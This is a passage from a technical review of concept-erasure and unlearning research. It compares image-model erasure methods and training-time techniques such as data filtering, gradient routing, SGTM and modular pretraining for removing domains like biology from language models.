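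The second step also treats a share of the target's region as a share of the prompts for all other concepts. Wang and colleagues had 65 concepts in their main list and found five close neighbours for dog. Even if every prompt for those five fell in the shared region, they would make up only 5/64, or 8%, of the prompts for other concepts, far less than 89%. A bound on the damage to neighbours alone would avoid this problem but not the previous one.

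The researchers checked their assumptions on real models. Six methods for erasing "horse" moved the activations for horse prompts by about 6 to 16 units on average. One of them, TRUST, moved horse prompts by 15.8 units, neighbours by 8.8 and unrelated concepts by 3.1. This supports the idea that edits spread to related concepts, but averages can't show that every activation has to move. The checks of L also compared prompts within the original model, while the proof compares the original model with the edited one.

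The theorem therefore doesn't show that clean erasure is impossible for overlapping concepts. The experiments are better evidence, though only about existing methods.

### Thirteen methods on the same targets

Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely studied open model. The target concepts were dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. They built the indirect prompts from words that often accompany the target in image captions, such as "saddle" and "jockey" for horse. The neighbour score is the classifier's accuracy on related concepts after erasure, as a percentage of its accuracy before. The table gives averages over the five targets for seven of the methods.

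| Method | How it acts | Target missing on direct prompts (%) | Target returns on indirect prompts (%) | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 58.7 | 100.0 |
| UCE | Direct weight edit | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | Inference-time | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tuning against attacks | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | Inference-time | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 |
| SLD | Inference-time | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
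| RECE | Direct weight edit | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Fine-tuning against attacks | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method averaged both above 90% on direct erasure and above 80 on neighbouring concepts. TRUST came fairly close, with 94.2% and 76.4. The type of method mattered less than how broadly it intervened, since SEOT and SLD both act at inference time but had very different results. The damage was mostly confined to neighbouring concepts, as twelve of the thirteen methods scored above 85 on unrelated ones. The exception was STEREO, which scored 70.8.

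Castle was easier to remove cleanly than dog. SEOT erased castle from 98% of direct prompts, with a neighbour score of 98.2. It erased dog from only 68%, and indirect prompts then produced dogs 30% of the time, up from 27%. STEREO's neighbour score was 32.0 for castle and 1.8 for dog. STEREO moved neighbours' activations by a distance nearly proportional to the estimated κ, but four other fine-tuning methods fitted this pattern much less well.

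Overlap explains only part of the difference between targets. STEREO damaged castle's neighbours far more than SEOT did, although κ was the same. *SAeUron* (2025), which deletes features found by a sparse autoencoder, had a neighbour score of 82.5 for horse but 4.3 for dog, although their κ values were similar (0.81 and 0.89). When Wang and colleagues tested four methods on five more targets, the average neighbour score fell only from 65.0 for snake (κ = 0.37) to 58.8 for car (κ = 0.83). Across all ten targets, the only cases with direct erasure above 90% and a neighbour score above 80 involved castle or snake.

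The neighbour score also counts some successful deletion as damage. The neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A model that still draws labradors has not lost the concept of a dog, yet an image of a labrador counts as a successful erasure if the classifier ranks "labrador" above "dog". STEREO's score of 1.8 therefore partly reflects successful deletion of dogs. Donkeys and zebras are a fairer test of damage from deleting horses.

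The estimate of κ depends on the step and the model. For castle, it was 0.77 at step 10 and 0.27 at step 25, although the ranking of the targets changed little. On the newer model SDXL, it was 0.72. Damage to neighbouring concepts can also be worse in newer models. The fine-tuning method ESD erased dog for 75–78% of direct prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SDXL and FLUX, but its neighbour score was 93.5 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 77.1 on SDXL and 35.6 on FLUX. Wang and colleagues could not measure κ usefully on FLUX, where even aeroplanes and teapots seemed to overlap almost completely.

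### Whether style comes away more cleanly

Wang and colleagues tested only objects. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) built *UnlearnCanvas*, a benchmark that covers both objects and styles. They took 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object and used photo-editing software to render every photograph in 60 styles. They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the resulting images and used nine methods to erase one style or object at a time. Finally, they used classifiers to label the images the edited models produced.

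Later methods use the same benchmark. In *SAEmnesia*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with labels so that each concept would have a single feature, which they could then suppress. The table compares their results with two of the original nine methods and with the average of all nine. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

| Method | What it erased | Target missing | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
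|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine | Style | 82.1 | 80.6 | 76.3 |
| Average of nine | Object | 69.7 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| ESD | Style | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 |
| ESD | Object | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |
| SalUn | Style | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| SalUn | Object | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| SAEmnesia | Style | 96.6 | 98.7 | 99.3 |
| SAEmnesia | Object | 94.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |

When the target is an object, "other kind kept" measures how well the model still produces the styles. On average, the methods removed styles more cleanly than objects, but SalUn did slightly better on objects. One possible reason is that SalUn trains the model to draw a different object in place of the target, while ESD only pushes the model away from the target. After ESD erased an object, the model often drew vague shapes that the classifier labelled as sea or trees. The gap has also narrowed. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse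 Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), the best method scored 94.0, 96.1 and 95.9% on the three measures for objects.

The benchmark makes style unusually easy to separate from content. Its styles resemble photo filters, and every object appears equally often in every style, so style and content vary independently. A classifier identified the styles in generated images with 98% accuracy. On WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, a similar classifier identified the intended style in only 56.7% of the images from one fine-tuned model. Real artists also tend to return to the same subjects, so including an artist's name in a prompt can affect what the model depicts as well as the style.

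The clean results also depend on training the autoencoder on the style to be erased. When Cassano and colleagues trained theirs on half of the styles and erased the others, the target style was missing from only 53.1% of images, compared with 96.6% for styles included in training.

Erasing a combination of style and object was even harder. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove dogs in the style of Van Gogh while keeping other dogs and other images in that style. ESD removed the combination from 91.4% of images, but it kept only 4.9% of other objects in the same style and 14.7% of dogs in other styles. SalUn kept 62.5% of the other objects and 70.9% of the other dogs, but it removed the combination only 42.2% of the time.

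Tests on real artists gave the opposite result to the benchmark. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) used five methods to erase ten objects and 15 artists, then requested similar objects and similar artists. After erasure, the classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to between 64.3% and 82.7% for similar objects, and from 69.0% to between 22.8% and 61.0% for similar artists. All five methods did more damage to similar artists than to similar objects, even allowing for the lower starting point. For example, erasing Hieronymus Bosch made a model worse at imitating Albrecht Altdorfer. Amara and colleagues deliberately tested hard cases by choosing artists who resemble the erased one.

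Style also seems to be spread more widely through the network. In *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) measured how much each of a model's 16 cross-attention layers contributed to erasure by replacing them one at a time with the matching layer from an edited model. The most important layer accounted for 21% of the effect for artistic styles, 26% for objects and 72% for celebrities, averaged over more than 70 targets of each type.

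They then measured damage to eight closely related, eight moderately related and eight distant concepts for each target. The closest eight accounted for 34.5% of the total damage after style erasure and 39.4% after object erasure, while the most distant eight accounted for 32.5% and 29.4%. These shares don't show which kind of erasure does more damage overall, but they suggest that protecting only similar artists would leave much of the damage from style erasure in place.

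Explicitly protecting other concepts can still help. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), a method called CARE removed slightly more of Van Gogh's style than an earlier method. It also made smaller changes to images in the styles of Picasso, Monet and Caravaggio, but slightly larger changes to images in Andy Warhol's style.

### Editing directions that other concepts barely use

In *HOSE*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) try to prevent damage by restricting how an edit can change the weights. They collect the text vectors of concepts to keep and find the directions along which those vectors vary most. They then edit the key and value weights only along the remaining directions, so the edit should have little effect on those concepts.

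With enough concepts to keep, every direction has some variation from them, just as no linear map could delete one of many superposed features and leave all the others unchanged. HOSE therefore lets the edit use directions along which the kept concepts vary less than a set threshold. Wei and colleagues set a strict threshold for the early layers, where small disturbances affect the final picture more, and a looser one for most of the deeper layers.

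The method was tested on Van Gogh's style using the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. If it removes only that style, the score should fall for Van Gogh prompts and stay the same for other styles.

| Method | Van Gogh prompts | Other styles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.89 | 27.60 |
| SPEED | 26.89 | 27.24 |
| HOSE | 26.40 | 27.18 |
| UCE | 26.33 | 26.35 |
| RECE | 25.39 | 26.53 |

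HOSE lowered the target score about as much as UCE did, with much less loss on other styles. RECE lowered the target score further but lost more on other styles. The scores don't show how much of the style remained, because a picture of the right subject without Van Gogh's brushwork still partly matches the prompt.

The results varied more for objects. HOSE reduced detections of parachutes by 97.2%, but of tench, a kind of fish, by only 63.9% and of cassette players by only 55.6%. Wei and colleagues think cassette players were harder to erase because they overlap too much with other electronic devices. Erasing tench also reduced detections of churches and cassette players by 11.1% each, perhaps because the edit suppressed shared textures. Each of these two drops may amount to only a few images, since most of the percentages are multiples of 1/36.

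Wei and colleagues also used HOSE to remove nudity and violence, and tested different thresholds. They counted exposed body parts detected in the images and measured image quality with FID, where lower is better. The original model had 560 detections and an FID of 32.57. A strict threshold in every layer left 178 detections with an FID of 31.26, and a loose one left 54 with an FID of 40.28. HOSE, which chooses thresholds by layer, left 116 detections with an FID of 34.87. That detection count is exactly halfway between the other two, and the halfway FID would be 35.77. Choosing thresholds by layer therefore slightly improved the trade-off between removing nudity and preserving image quality, but did not eliminate it.

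## Training models to keep a domain of knowledge apart

Methods that edit a finished model have to work with the arrangement of concepts that training produced. Developers could instead try to separate concepts during training.

### Leaving the domain out

The simplest way is data filtering, which removes text about the unwanted subject before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on web text. Their strictest filter dropped every document with two or more listed terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, although they could still use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them.

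Removing whole documents discards harmless text, since a long history of a cleaning company might contain one sentence about a dangerous mixture. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed single tokens instead. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. After medical tokens were replaced with a placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents made it only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power. The filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology.

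Either kind of filter has to find the unwanted text first. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that to catch 98% of the hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier had to flag so much text that 56% of it was harmless. A less sensitive classifier would let more hazardous text through, and the model would learn from it.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights it can change. In ordinary training, the network predicts the next token, and the training program works back from the error to calculate how each weight should change. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text. If biology text can change only a small reserved part of the network, developers can later remove the network's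 knowledge of biology by setting the weights in that part to zero.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues made the token "California" train a single number in the activations of a model's middle layers. The tokens most closely aligned with that number afterwards included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had routed none of them. They call this effect absorption and suggest that it happens in three steps:

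1. Labelled text creates useful features in the reserved part.
2. Those features also become active on related text without labels, and improve the predictions there.
3. Little error remains on that text, so training changes the other weights less.

A toy model shows why this helps when labels are missing. Suppose a network predicts biology text correctly when r + b = 1, where r is an ordinary weight and b is a reserved one. Both start at zero. Training on labelled biology text raises only b, while training on unlabelled biology text raises both equally. If one biology text in five has no label, r grows a fifth as fast as b, and training stops at r = 1/6 and b = 5/6. Deleting b therefore leaves a sixth of what the network learned. If the labelled texts were filtered out instead, the network would still learn all of it from the unlabelled ones, given enough training.

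Cloud and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of those about trees and forests. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering did, but the model also became worse at the other stories.

They then routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the reserved part badly damaged predictions on all text, so they briefly retrained the model on general text and then on two virology documents. Its loss (average prediction error) was still 0.18 above the original on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The virology figure was almost the same when they left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the method had removed more than those words.

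### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a stricter version of Cloud and colleagues' method. That method blocked the error signal at certain activations, which also disturbed the training of earlier layers and let unwanted text change some of the ordinary weights. SGTM calculates all the weight changes normally and then discards the unwanted ones.

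In the main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each of its 16 layers they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. The treatment of each article depended on its group:

| Group | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
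| Labelled as biology | Uses all weights | Discards changes to ordinary weights | Reserved only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Sets reserved weights to zero | Normal | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | Uses all weights | Normal | Both |

The training in the second row teaches the model to work without its reserved part, so that deleting that part at the end does less damage. Only a tenth of the articles on other subjects went into this group. The rest went into the unlabelled group so that the reserved part could absorb any biology in them.

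To measure how much escapes absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained smaller models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the Spanish. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the ordinary weights. In their largest model for this test, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more. Spanish is a favourable case because it shares few words with English, whereas biology shares a great deal with medicine.

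The Wikipedia experiment is a harder test. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, where 99% means that an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 1% of the computing power.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring fields | General knowledge |
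|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge because they freed training time for other articles. SGTM removed the most biology, but it damaged knowledge of neighbouring fields much more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers the better trade-off, because at any given loss on neighbouring fields it leaves less biology in the model. That advantage matters most to a developer whose priority is removal, while one who wants the best medical model for a fixed budget, and can accept a little more leftover biology, would do better with the weak filter.

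SGTM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering. The SGTM model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text to match the ordinary model on biology. The strictly filtered model also needed 350, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. An ordinary model that had biology removed after training with RMU, a method that scrambles activations, needed only 50. The SGTM model at first recovered faster than a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general knowledge, although both took about as long to recover fully. Shilov and colleagues conclude from the faster initial recovery that some of the removal was superficial.

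With the settings above, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. This is a problem for a developer who wants to keep the reserved part for trusted users and delete it for everyone else. Letting biology text change more of the shared weights and enlarging the reserved part cut the penalty before deletion to 30%, but also cut the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

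### One model with several removable parts

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built GRAM, a method that adds a small module for each restricted domain to every layer of the model. The restricted domains they used were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Text from a domain always trains that domain's module, but changes the shared weights only some of the time. A developer can then switch each module on or off for each user.

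GRAM came close to matching separate filtered models at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using one training run instead of five. The gap between what the models kept and what they lost widened with size. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every domain, while larger ones learn more domain-specific knowledge that a model cannot pick up from other text. They trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

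A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when every text had a label. It trains a shared model without the restricted domains, then adds a small set of extra weights for each domain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the domain out of the shared weights, however this is done. GRAM did better when half the labels were missing. Its loss on the removed domains then matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for both filtering and the simpler method. GRAM also worked better with several modules switched on at once.

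### Does entanglement cause collateral damage?

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning does more damage when the unwanted knowledge shares structure with the rest. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found evidence for this in image classifiers. They defined an entanglement score:

score = (spread of retain set + spread of forget set) / average separation

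- The spread of a set is the average squared distance of its activations from their own average.
- The separation is the squared distance from a set's average to the average of all the data. The formula takes the mean of the two sets' separations.

Suppose each activation is one number, with the retain set at 0 and 2 and the forget set at 4 and 6. Each set has a spread of 1 and a separation of 4, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget set moves to 2 and 4, each separation falls to 1 and the score rises to 2.

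Zhao and colleagues chose sets of 3,000 images with low, medium and high entanglement scores, then tried to make the classifiers forget each set. Every unlearning method did worse on the highly entangled images than on the least entangled ones. But the sets may also have differed in other ways that affect unlearning. Zhao and colleagues also found that memorised images, which a model could classify only because it had trained on them, were generally harder to unlearn.

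Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, avoided this problem by changing the model while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six models on Wikipedia, each with 254 million weights. Five used SGTM to separate biology from the rest, for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of training, and one did not use it. The researchers did not delete the reserved part afterwards, because they wanted SGTM only to change how entangled the models were.

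To check that SGTM had separated biology from other subjects, they averaged the final-layer activations for each text and compared the two groups on three measures, including Zhao and colleagues' score. On all three, models with more SGTM showed more separation. The largest jump came between 40% and 60%, which left three fairly entangled models and three fairly separated ones. As a control, they compared biology's neighbouring fields with more distant subjects, which SGTM had not tried to separate. These moved apart too, but only a quarter to a third as much.

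They then applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- **Weighted gradient ascent** increases the error on biology text, especially where the model is confident, while training on the text to keep.
- **Weight divergence regularisation** trains on the text to keep while pushing the weights away from their original values.
- **RMU** scrambles the activations for biology text and holds the others in place.

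The table compares the most separated models with the fully entangled one when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

| Unlearning method | Added loss on retained text | Added loss on neighbouring fields |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars | Lower, with overlapping error bars |
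| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The middle method may have gained least because it never uses biology text, so nothing directs it at the separated part. RMU's improvement is large in proportion but small in absolute terms, since RMU did very little damage to retained text in any model. Under RMU, the model with 20% SGTM did about as well as the separated models, even though it had measured as entangled.

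This is stronger evidence than the comparison between sets of images, because neither the forget set nor the unlearning method can explain the differences. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other properties of the models besides entanglement. One likely example is where knowledge is stored, since SGTM is designed to concentrate biology knowledge in a few weights. Knowledge stored in one place may be easier to remove, whatever its activations look like.

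Another possibility is that the separated models had learned less biology to begin with. Shilov and colleagues measured their 85% penalty before deletion on a model of the same size, trained with SGTM throughout. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's loss from its own starting point, so a rise of 0.4 may not mean that the same knowledge was removed from a model that had learned biology well as from one that had learned it poorly. The memorisation result is another reason to expect weakly learned material to be easier to unlearn.

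Chance differences between training runs could also have affected the results. The researchers repeated each unlearning run five times, but those repeats do not measure how much two models trained in the same way would differ. A useful next test would compare models with equal knowledge of biology, using several training runs at each level of separation.

### Subjects, uses and values

All these methods require developers to decide what to separate before or during training. If they later discover another dangerous subject, the network has no part reserved for it that they can delete. Absorption reduces the number of labels needed, but developers still have to provide enough to establish the domain.

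Even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, made the model worse at the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, because biology helps with all three. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others entangled with it. Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the abilities overlap substantially.

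None of these methods can split a single fact that has both harmful and harmless uses, such as which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Switchable modules partly get around this by letting the developer limit the fact to trusted users. A poisons adviser could use the whole model, for example, while the public uses it without the module. The whole model would still support both the harmful and harmless uses of the fact.

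Values are harder to assign to a module because they may not be confined to a particular set of texts. Honesty, for example, can appear in a chemistry lesson or a letter about a boiler. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or following a set of principles. In earlier studies they discuss, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, possibly because they had learned less about what to avoid.

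Labels can describe behaviour instead of text. Cloud and colleagues trained a simple agent to move around a grid containing a diamond, which they wanted it to reach, and a ghost, which they did not. When they could see which one the agent reached, they used that attempt to train only the matching module. The diamond module alone then produced mostly the desired behaviour, even when they could check only a small share of attempts. The method might extend to values that show up in recognisable actions. However, the two goals here were distinct squares on a grid, whereas honest and dishonest answers can draw on nearly all the same knowledge.

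The language models in the routing studies are also small, with at most 5 billion weights, and their developers judged them mainly by prediction loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too weak to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions.

### When one concept is stored several times

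Networks can also separate knowledge that developers would like them to combine. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) gave a model several copies of its vocabulary, so that "boiler" had a different token in each, and encoded each training passage with one copy. The copies followed identical patterns, so a network could in principle learn English once and use it for all of them.

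The networks largely learned each copy separately. With eight copies, a model with 42 million weights needed five times as many steps to reach a given loss as with one. The final loss also rose with the number of copies in models from about 1 million to 1 billion weights. A shared solution existed, but ordinary training did not find it. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start of training, the model learned as fast as it did with a single vocabulary.

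Showing models the same passage in two vocabularies often did not help either. The models learned to translate almost perfectly, but most kept separate representations for everything else. With eight copies, a model with about 1 billion weights began to share more of its representations only when translations made up half of its data.

Real languages showed a similar pattern. Howe and Wingate trained models with 87 to 620 million weights on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Early in training, models with a normal shared vocabulary did only slightly better than models with completely separate ones, which suggests that the models shared little between the languages. The researchers make no claim about larger models, but they cite work by Goldman and colleagues in which leading models often failed to recall a fact in one language when Wikipedia contained it only in another.

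Storing knowledge separately can protect it. In another test, a model trained on short biographies of 15,000 invented people recalled 84% of the facts in them. When the model also saw the same facts as questions and answers, the two formats competed for its limited capacity, and recall in the biography format fell to 19%. When each format had its own vocabulary, recall fell only to 52%, but facts learned in one format were almost completely unavailable in the other.

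A network may therefore divide its knowledge by language or format when a developer wants to divide it by subject. Deleting what a model learned about poisons from English textbooks could leave a second copy learned from Chinese ones. Gradient routing could miss that copy too, because absorption works only if the unlabelled text uses features already in the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues' leakage test does not rule this out, since their labelled and unlabelled Spanish stories were of the same kind. A stricter test would label biology text in one language, leave it unlabelled in another, and check for biology knowledge in both after deletion.
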